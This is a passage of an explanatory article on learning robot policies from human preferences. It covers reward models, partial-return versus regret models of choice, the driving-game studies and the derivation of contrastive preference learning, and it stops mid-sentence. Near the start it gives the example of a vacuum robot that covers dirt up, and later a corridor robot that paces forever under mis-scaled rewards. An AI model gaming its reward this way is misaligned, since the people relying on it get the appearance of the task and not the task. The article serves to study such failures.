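# Learning robot policies directly from preferences, without a reward model

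## How do robots usually learn from comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots and simulated agents from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of behaviour, and adjusts the robot by trial and error until its total score is high. Without a hand-written formula, the usual preference-based approach, called the two-stage method, fits a reward model, typically a neural network, to people's choices and then runs reinforcement learning with the model's output as the reward. Direct methods, most of them published since 2023, skip the reward model. Some also skip reinforcement learning and train the robot's behaviour on the choices themselves.

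Writing a reward for a robot can be hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where it is not clear what function of the robot's sensor readings the reward should be. A reward that looks sensible can also lead to the wrong behavior. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. A person who could not write a good reward for either task can still tell whether an egg has been scrambled well.

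### Two clips of a drawer

A person might watch two short clips of a robot arm in front of a closed drawer. In clip A, the gripper hooks the handle and pulls the drawer halfway out. In clip B, it bumps the front panel and slides off, so the person picks A.

At each time step the arm is in a state $s$, which might be its joint angles and the drawer's position, or just a camera image. It then takes an action $a$, such as a small movement of the gripper. The policy $\pi(a|s)$, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. Each clip shows a segment, which is a short recorded sequence of states and actions. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that longer segments can carry more information per choice, but the choices may get noisier.

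The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Three other quantities are defined from these two.

- The state value $V(s)$ is the discounted total reward to expect from state $s$ onwards under a given policy.
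- The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same total if the robot takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

If the gripper is at the handle and $V$ is 8, pulling might have a $Q$ of 9 and letting go a $Q$ of 5, so their advantages would be 1 and −3. In ordinary reinforcement learning, no action has an advantage above zero when measured against the best possible policy, because no action can improve on that policy. This optimal advantage therefore measures how much worse an action is than optimal behaviour, assuming the robot acts optimally afterwards.

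### Fitting a reward model to the choices

To learn from the click on clip A, a method needs some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1950s statistics. Write $R(A)$ for the partial return of clip A, the sum of the rewards within it. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring A equal $R(A) - R(B)$. If the drawer-pulling clip has a partial return of 1.5 and the fumble 0.5, the log-odds are 1 and the person picks A with probability 0.73. A gap of 3 raises that to 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts who will win. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction about clips of equal length, and comparing such clips cannot determine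 the constant.

The reward model $\hat r$ starts out with arbitrary outputs. Training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. With the numbers above, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B, so surprising choices pull harder on the network. Each step of training raises the model's rewards along the preferred clip and lowers them along the other. Nothing in the label marks which moment of the clip earned the preference; only many comparisons together can pin that down.

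Comparing clips takes people little time. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and answered each comparison in three to five seconds, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per task. The training formula also allowed for a 10% chance that an answer was random, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even when one clip is clearly better.

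A rival view is that people judge clips by regret rather than partial return. Regret is how far the behaviour falls short of what optimal behaviour would have achieved from the same states.

### From reward model to policy

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons during training. The agent acted, people compared new clips of its behavior, the reward model was updated, and the agent continued learning. Most later robotics work is offline, meaning the robot learns from a fixed set of recordings and gathers no new experience during training. Typically, a few hundred comparisons cover a small part of the set, and the fitted reward model then scores the rest.

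The standard update for $Q$ causes a problem in offline learning because it uses the value of the best action in the next state, chosen from all possible actions. These include out-of-distribution actions, which are absent from the data in that state. The network's values for these actions are guesses, and taking the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high.

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids the search. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimate the value of the best actions from recorded actions alone. Researchers call the combination of a learned reward model with IQL P-IQL, and it is the common two-stage baseline in this field. It has four learned parts:

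1. **The reward model** $\hat r(s,a)$, fitted to the comparisons as above.
2. **The state value** $V(s)$, fitted to the $Q$-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error. At a setting of $\tau = 0.9$, an action whose $Q$ lies above $V$ weighs nine times as much as one whose $Q$ lies below. If half the recorded actions in a state have a $Q$ of 0 and half a $Q$ of 10, the ordinary average is 5, but this fit settles at 9, close to the best action in the data.
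3. **The action value** $Q(s,a)$, fitted to the target $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the state that came next in the recording.
4. **The policy** $\pi(a|s)$, trained to imitate recorded actions with weight $e^{\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$. At $\beta = 0$ every action counts equally and the step is plain behaviour cloning, the supervised imitation of recorded actions. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the imitation on actions with a high advantage.

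The reward model is used only in the target for $Q$, but its errors can grow before they reach the policy. Suppose it gives 0.1 too much whenever the gripper hovers near the handle, perhaps because the preferred clips contained a lot of hovering. Because $Q$ adds up discounted future rewards, at $\gamma = 0.99$ it overestimates the value of hovering forever by $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. Adding 0.1 for every action in every state would raise all values equally and leave the advantages unchanged, so the harm comes from errors that favour one action over another. The exponential weight in the policy step then enlarges the error further. At $\beta = 3$, an advantage that is one unit too high multiplies an action's weight by about 20.

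Reward models make such errors in practice. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, plotted learned against true rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the model had missed the structure of the true reward. Hejna and Sadigh found that a reward model underfits if trained for too few steps and overfits if trained for too many, and that both make the final policy worse. They also reimplemented an existing method that combines a reward model with IQL. Its published score on one Hopper dataset was about 12, while their version, with more careful tuning and extra data augmentation, scored 70.

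Some of the fragility comes from offline reinforcement learning itself. On another Hopper dataset in the same comparison, IQL had a standard deviation of 41.5 points between training runs even with the true reward. This instability is one motive for removing reinforcement learning as well as the reward model.

### Rewarding randomness

Several direct methods depend on a variant called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, so the quantity to maximise becomes the expected discounted sum of

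$$r(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s).$$

The term $-\log \pi(a|s)$ is large when the policy takes an action to which it gave a low probability, so a policy that spreads its choices receives a larger bonus on average. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that the objective reduces to the ordinary one as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, since the bonus vanishes.

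The best policy under this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Suppose there are two ways of gripping the handle, with $Q$-values of 1.0 and 0.5. The policy uses the better grip 62% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$. Ordinary reinforcement learning would always use the better grip, so its policy would contain no information about how close the second grip came. The probabilities in a maximum entropy policy preserve that information, so a method can calculate advantages from the policy without fitting them separately. A closely related objective replaces the bonus for randomness with a penalty for deviating from a fixed reference policy, usually an imitation of the data.

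### What a direct method leaves out

Methods described as "without a reward model" are of two kinds, which remove quite different amounts of the usual training setup. Inverse preference learning, the method of Hejna and Sadigh, drops only the reward network. It is still reinforcement learning and keeps $Q$, $V$ and the policy. Since $Q$ already contains the reward, the method recovers it as $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted value of the next state, and fits this implicit reward to the comparisons.

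*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) goes further by dropping the reward model and both value functions and training only the policy, with a supervised loss. An and colleagues also do without rewards and values, but they train a second network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. After training on a few hundred human labels, this network can label a large set of unlabelled recordings. Hejna and colleagues use a similar predictor when human labels are scarce. The predictor doesn't score single actions, so it is not a reward model in the usual sense, but it is another model that has to be trained and can make mistakes.

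The idea of learning a policy directly from comparisons is older than deep reward models. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots for which no good simulator existed. The robot showed a behaviour, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the robot generated new candidates, within a limit of a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. Despite the title, the robot learned a score from the rankings, a weighted sum over the sensor and motor states it passed through, so the method is closer to a precursor of the two-stage approach.

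A year later Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, learned policies without fitting a reward. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever of two short runs is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. Each answer updates a probability distribution over policies. The expert in their tests was a program that answered according to this assumption, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works with people. Wirth and colleagues describe a third route, which Fürnkranz and colleagues took in 2012. Classifiers learn which of two actions is better in a given state, and the policy takes the action that wins the most of these comparisons.

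In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from comparisons with a two-stage method: train a reward model, then use it for reinforcement learning. They trained deep networks on Atari games and simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human time. After that, the two-stage method became the default.

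### The test beds and their labels

Research on direct methods often uses four sets of simulated tasks, including MetaWorld and D4RL. In MetaWorld, a robot arm does tabletop jobs such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole, and performance is usually measured as the percentage of successful attempts. D4RL, a collection of recorded data for offline learning, includes locomotion tasks in which a simulated body must move forward without falling over. Its scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. Its "medium-replay" datasets contain recordings of an agent as it trains to roughly a third of expert performance, and its "medium-expert" datasets mix mediocre and expert behaviour.

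The other two, also part of D4RL, are harder. Adroit is a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and most preference studies use its pen-handling task. In Kitchen, a robot with nine degrees of freedom must finish several chores in sequence, such as opening a microwave and then turning off a switch.

The labels vary as much as the tasks. On MetaWorld they usually come from a script. Hejna and colleagues trained an expert agent to 100% success and used its value estimates to decide which of two 64-step segments was better. Scripts take little effort, label consistently, and can produce thousands of comparisons. But a script has to follow some formula for preferences, and a method that assumes the same formula has an advantage it may not have when people provide the labels.

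Human labels are the better test, but there are few of them. The D4RL tasks come with 100 to 500 comparisons each. An and colleagues collected their labels using an existing protocol, in which they listed desirable behaviours, such as keeping balance in Hopper, and told the labeller to judge accordingly. Human labels also need to be interpreted with care, since Hejna and colleagues learned from the creators of one widely used walking dataset that a single person had labelled it using rules planned in advance.

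## What does a preference between two movements reveal?

When a person picks one of two clips, the choice shows which clip they liked better but not why. A learning method therefore needs an assumption about what the person compared, and the two main candidates are partial return and regret. Contrastive preference learning is based on regret, so whether people really judge that way matters for direct methods.

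### Rewards collected or mistakes made

The partial-return model is the Bradley–Terry formula already given, in which the log-odds of picking A are $R(A) - R(B)$. The regret model keeps the formula but replaces the score. For a segment $\sigma$ with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}.$$

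The star marks values under the best possible policy, so $A^*$ is the optimal advantage. A segment made only of optimal actions has zero regret, and each suboptimal action increases the regret.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, five steps from its goal, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In segment A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the first model predicts an even split. The second model, the regret model, compares the segments by their optimal advantages. The robot's best possible return from its starting point is −5. If it steps away, it receives −1 and has six steps to go, so its best possible total is −7 and the step's optimal advantage is −2. A step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0. The advantages sum to 0 for A and −4 for B, so the regret model predicts that about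 98% of choices will go to A.

If every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle of a segment cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

Regret then combines partial return with how much the robot's situation improved or worsened. The two models predict the same preference when both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids choosing between them by comparing whole trajectories with the same start and end, but this makes it harder to tell which action led to the preference. Robot studies mostly compare short clips cut from longer recordings, for which the models can predict different preferences.

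### The delivery van experiment

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model and tested it on people using a driving game they built on a 10-by-10 grid. A delivery van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. The van loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1.

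The researchers collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, drove the van through practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The two models disagree on many of the pairs. This makes the test better at distinguishing the models, but its results are a poor guide to how much the choice of model matters for ordinary segments.

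Each model used the game's true rewards and a fitted scale to predict choices that had not been used to fit it. The partial return model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. On a geometric average, the models assigned probabilities of roughly 54% and 56% to the answers people gave. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

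A second check supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards within a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more.

Knox and colleagues got the best fit, with a loss of 0.548, by fitting separate weights for the partial return, the value of the end state and the value of the start state. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the end state's weight was 0.94 and the start state's was −0.53. Pure regret would give weights of 1 and −1, and pure partial return would give 0 and 0. So these people gave nearly full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half weight to where it had started. Assuming that a fixed share of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the fits.

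The researchers then fitted a reward function to the human choices under each model, computed the best policy for that function and scored the policy with the true rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often.

The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. On the first batch of 1,437 preferences, it scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999.

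### What unlimited comparisons could settle

The −12.7 arises because comparisons made according to partial return can fail to reveal which policies are optimal. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited choices made according to it, covering every possible pair of segments, are enough to determine which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state.

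They also proved that partial return can fail this test in three situations:

- **Episodes can end at different times.** The constant that equal-length comparisons leave open then matters. If the corridor robot's −1 per step becomes +1, the predicted choices stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever.
- **People make no errors and outcomes depend on chance.** Suppose a gamble wins or loses with equal probability, a loss costs 10, and the safe option pays 0. A person judging by partial return ranks a win above safety and safety above a loss, whether the win pays 9 or 11. Gambling is the right choice only at 11.
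- **Segments are one step long.** The discount factor then has no effect on partial return, so the choices contain no information about it.

Differing episode lengths caused the failure in the driving game. The second batch included segments in which the episode ended early, with the reward after the end fixed at zero, and these segments determined the constant. Without them, the score fell back to −12.7. The constant does not cause this problem in a task of fixed length.

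In simulations on 100 random maps, the regret model had a smaller lead over the partial-return model. Each model learned from artificial labels generated by its own formula. With 30 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, regret succeeded on 96 maps and partial return on 91. The lead also depended on segment length. With 20-step segments and error-free labels, the two models performed about equally well. Robot clips are often longer than 20 steps, although a step on a grid is a bigger decision than one small movement of an arm.

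Calculating regret while learning a reward also takes a lot of computation. Whenever the learner changes its estimate of the reward, the best policy may change, and so may the regret of every segment. Knox and colleagues approximated the optimal values using 70 policies prepared in advance. Training was slower than with partial return, and the loss sometimes spiked.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

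Most two-stage methods assume that people judge by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what those methods learn if people actually judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up a score for each step and compare the totals. A reward network trained on people's choices finds the step scores that best explain those choices. The same code therefore approximates the reward if the choices follow partial return, and the optimal advantage if they follow regret.

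Using the exact advantage as a reward does not change the optimal policy. In the corridor, the robot would receive 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. It gets the highest possible total, 0, by walking straight to the goal, which is also the best policy under the original reward of −1 per step. More generally, the best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0 and all worse actions have less, so a policy gets the maximum total of 0 only by acting optimally throughout.

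Such a reward is also easy to learn from, because it penalises a mistake immediately instead of many steps later. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward. This may be why two-stage methods work well even though partial return is a poor model of people's preferences.

If the fitted function is an advantage, though, the reinforcement learning stage is unnecessary because the robot can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. Contrastive preference learning expresses the advantage through the policy's log-probabilities.

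If the fitted scores are only approximate, their maximum may no longer be 0 in every state, which can mislead an agent that maximises their total. Suppose that in the corridor all the scores are 1.5 too high, so a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Pacing back and forth then adds 1 to the total every two steps. Without discounting, an agent that maximises the total will pace forever and never enter the goal. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action still walks straight to the goal, because 1.5 is more than −0.5.

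An error in the other direction can make every loop lose reward, so the agent tries to end the episode, which is harmful if the task is meant to continue. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the fitted scores in 1,080 simulated runs. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could use the most rewarding loop and whether the task was meant to end to predict which way did better. Training on segments that continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward after the end, moved the maximum scores closer to 0 but did not remove the error. All the labels in these runs followed the regret formula, so the experiment measures the mistake's effect on performance but does not show that people judge by regret.

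The reverse mistake matters more for direct methods that assume regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a machine with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, staying put gives a tiny negative reward and moving to the bad state gives zero. In the bad state, every action gives a reward of −1. People who compare single steps by partial return will prefer the move to the bad state. A learner that interprets their choices as comparisons of advantage concludes that moving is optimal and leaves the good state.

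In their 2022 simulations, Knox and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed regret did worse on partial-return labels than a learner that assumed partial return did on regret labels.

### When the person is wrong about the best behaviour

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues designed their game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was often hard to find. Regret still predicted choices better. But their participants knew every reward and had practised the game, whereas someone comparing two ways for a 24-joint hand to turn a pen may have little idea what the best movement would be.

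Marklund and Van Roy show how a learner can mistake a person's false belief for a goal. In their example, a robot on a grid is looking for a treasure on the right, and a person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip of the robot moving left. A learner that knows the grid's true layout, and assumes that the person knows it too, can explain this choice only by a large reward on the left.

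They propose scoring each segment by its bootstrapped return,

$$R(\sigma) + V(s_{\text{end}}),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of the rewards still to come, right or wrong. The learner fits the reward and $V$ together and then optimises only the reward, so the false belief ends up in $V$. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a version of this formula with the optimal value function as $V$.

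Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on two simulated people who shared a goal on a 25-cell grid but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but robot datasets often contain only a few hundred. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the estimates of the future then cancelled out.

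The human data do not clearly favour this model. The driving study tested a version with correct end-state values and no start-state value, and the policies learned with it were never better than those learned with regret. That test provides little evidence about people with false beliefs, the case the bootstrapped return was designed for.

The learner's discount factor may also differ from the person's. Suppose a robot can spend 1 unit of effort putting a tool away, which saves 2 units 100 steps later. Without discounting, this is a net gain of 1 unit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the saving is worth only 0.73 units, so the same action becomes a mistake. Knox and colleagues suggest that the learner should use the person's discount factor, but nobody can observe it. The standard formula also requires a constant discount factor per step, and people don't usually discount the future that way.

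People's preferences between clips may also depend on what they expect to happen next. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw on cognitive psychology to argue that people mentally continue an unfinished sequence and compare it with alternatives. People may choose different clips depending on whether they expect good or bad behaviour to follow. This supports looking beyond the rewards in a clip, but it fits poorly with a model that always assumes optimal behaviour afterwards. A related dispute is whether the optimal advantage measures regret when a weaker policy produced the clip.

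### Getting people to follow the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of looking for a better model of people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with the same driving game. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen, and others learned to calculate it. For a third group, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

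| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 39–43 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then judging a new game | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | No shift |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small shift (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

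Showing people the score is impossible in real use, because the true reward is unknown. Training is more practical, but training for regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and participants trained to do it reported more trouble focusing. There was also less room to improve, because untrained people's preferences in the new game already fitted the regret model better than the preferences of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. This is further evidence that regret describes people's preferences, though each group had only 10 people.

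Making people's choices more consistent with a preference model did not always produce a better reward function. Training people to judge by partial return in the original game made their choices fit the partial-return model better, but the rewards learned from those choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem.

They also exposed a limit of the 2022 evidence. In the original game, the outcome of every move was certain, so regret equaled the loss in expected return from the start of a segment to its end. The data therefore could not show whether people were judging the driver's decisions or the results. The two can differ when luck is involved. For example, buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins.

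To separate them, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel. They asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to judge by the change in expected return. The question didn't shift choices significantly in that direction, but it did shift them towards regret (p < 0.05). This is weak evidence that people judge decisions, because each group had 10 people and nobody had predicted the effect. Real robots slip and drop things by chance, so whether people judge decisions also matters outside the game.

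Human evidence from robotics is more limited. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot segments, with each segment's total reward shown above it as a tiebreaker. In one type of comparison, most volunteers chose the segment with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement could look clumsy or indirect. Regret could explain this, but so could a dislike of clumsy movement, which the reward function didn't account for.

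Both models also sum over the steps in a segment, weighting each step equally apart from any discounting. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) cites the peak-end rule from psychology, by which people give extra weight to an experience's most intense moments and its end. A robot that fumbles for most of a clip and then neatly closes a drawer might therefore get more credit than either sum would give it. To reduce the effect, the researchers played their clips on a loop and set no time limit for answering.

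## How does contrastive preference learning find a policy?

Fitting a reward under the regret model is slow because the learner has to keep re-estimating the best policy. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) avoids this by writing regret in terms of the policy's action probabilities.

### From regret to action probabilities

Hejna and colleagues begin with the discounted regret model. The person preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and rejected segment $\sigma^-$. Each segment has a discounted sum of optimal advantages, $\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)$. The log-odds of the person's choice equal the sum for $\sigma^+$ minus the sum for $\sigma^-$.

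Nobody knows $A^*$ in advance, since it depends on a reward that the person never wrote down. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning offers a way round this. Its best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, so turning these numbers into probabilities means dividing by their sum. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, show that the state value supplies this sum:

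$$V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi^*(a|s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha}.$$

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The difference $Q^* - V^*$ is the optimal advantage, so taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s).$$

The two ways of gripping the drawer handle have $Q$-values of 1.0 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$, the best policy uses them 62% and 38% of the time. The state value is 1.47, the sum of an average $Q$ of 0.81 and a randomness bonus of 0.66. Subtracting this from each $Q$-value gives advantages of −0.47 and −0.97, which are the logarithms of 0.62 and 0.38.

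CPL puts a trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ and gives each segment the score

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t), \qquad P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{S(\sigma^-)}}.$$

The formula no longer contains the reward, $Q$ or $V$. When $\gamma = 1$, $e^{S(\sigma)}$ is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions, raised to the power $\alpha$. The formula therefore predicts that people tend to prefer the clip whose actions the policy was more likely to take.

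Replacing the randomness bonus with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy $\mu$ changes $\log \pi$ to $\log(\pi/\mu)$. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this form to learn safe policies from recorded data. Kim and colleagues use a similar penalty to apply regret to language models, so that people can compare intermediate reasoning steps.

The substitution slightly changes what regret means. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an optimal action has an advantage of 0. Here even the better grip has an advantage of −0.47, because committing to one grip gives up the bonus for variety. If a state has only four actions, all equally good, each has a probability of 0.25 and, at $\alpha = 1$, an advantage of −1.39. A single good action would have an advantage close to 0. The formula therefore predicts that people will prefer a faultless clip with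 one good option at every step to a faultless clip with four, and it is hard to see why they would. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the difference is only 0.14 per step, but it adds up to almost 9 over 64 steps. The driving game tested ordinary regret, so its results support CPL's formula only approximately.

### One training step

The loss is the same cross-entropy as in reward learning, with the new scores:

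$$L(\pi) = -\log \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{S(\sigma^-)}},$$

averaged over the comparisons. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and each clip has two steps. The policy gives the preferred clip's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the rejected clip's actions 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.20 and 0.06. At $\alpha = 1$ the predicted chance of the person's choice is $0.20/0.26$, about 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the products become $0.20^{0.1} = 0.85$ and $0.06^{0.1} = 0.75$. The prediction falls to about 0.53 and the loss rises to 0.63, not far below the 0.69 of a coin flip.

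To predict 0.77 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy would have to make each preferred action about 400 times as likely as its rejected counterpart. In the 64-step clips that Hejna and colleagues used with this $\alpha$, a ratio of about 1.2 at every step is enough. A small $\alpha$ therefore keeps small differences at each step from adding up to extreme predictions in long clips.

One step of training looks like this:

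```
draw a batch of comparisons (preferred clip, rejected clip)
for each comparison:
    S_pos = sum over steps t of  γ^t · α · log π(a_t | s_t),  preferred clip
    S_neg = the same sum for the rejected clip
    p     = 1 / (1 + exp(S_neg − S_pos))
    loss  = −log p
average the losses over the batch
adjust the weights of π slightly to lower the average
```

In their main version, Hejna and colleagues also multiply `S_neg` by 0.5, a regulariser that favours actions present in the data.

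At $\gamma = 1$, the loss pushes up the log-probability of every action in the preferred clip and pushes down that of every action in the rejected clip, all with the same strength, $\alpha(1-p)$. A fumble in the preferred clip is therefore reinforced as strongly as the pull that opened the drawer, and, as in reward learning, only other comparisons can correct this. If both clips contain the same action in the same state, the two pushes cancel.

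The calculation uses neither next states nor value estimates. It needs whole segments in memory at once, which Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation. In their MetaWorld experiments with state inputs, a batch of 96 comparisons contained 12,288 recorded actions. The policy was small, with two hidden layers of 512 units. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and the first 200,000 were behaviour cloning.

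For these tasks, the policy was a bell curve of fixed width centred on the one action the network suggested. Apart from constants, the log-probability of a recorded action is then the negative of its squared distance from the suggested action. With this policy, CPL moves the network's suggestions towards the robot's actions in preferred clips and away from those in rejected clips.

### Why not learn the advantage directly?

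It might seem simpler to train an ordinary network $A_\theta(s,a)$ on the same comparisons and turn it into a policy afterwards. But a valid optimal advantage has to satisfy

$$\sum_a e^{A(s,a)/\alpha} = 1$$

in every state, and nothing in an ordinary network enforces this. Suppose the network's advantages for the two grips are both 1 too high. Their exponentials then sum to 2.72, so they are not probabilities. If the network makes the same error everywhere, its predictions for clips of equal length don't change, and the comparisons give no signal to correct it. This is the same undetermined constant that made the corridor robot pace back and forth.

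Dividing by the sum fixes the problem when there are two grips, but for a 24-joint hand with only ten settings per joint, the sum has $10^{24}$ terms in each state and changes whenever the network's weights change. A policy network avoids this sum because its output is already a probability distribution. For a short list of actions, the last layer divides by the total. For continuous actions, the formula for a bell curve includes the normalizing factor for any centre and width.

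This convenience restricts the shapes the policy can take. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted policies of any shape, so they kept an unnormalised $Q$-network. They then had to estimate the sum from samples and train a second network to draw actions. A single bell curve requires neither step, but it has only one peak. If a gripper can reach a handle from the left or the right, a curve that covers both may be centred on the gap between them, where the gripper misses the handle.

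### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function consistent if it is the optimal advantage for at least one reward function. They prove that CPL always learns a consistent one, however little data it has. For a learned policy $\hat\pi$, use $r(s,a) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(a|s)$ as the reward. Under the maximum-entropy objective, any policy $\pi$ then collects, on average, the following amount in each state:

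$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha \log \hat\pi(a|s) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\big] = -\alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi\big).$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise, so no policy's total can exceed 0, and only $\hat\pi$ reaches 0. The earlier finding that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged therefore also holds in maximum-entropy learning.

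Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove something more general for finite problems. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose the state values $v(s)$ freely. Exactly one reward function then makes that policy optimal with those values:

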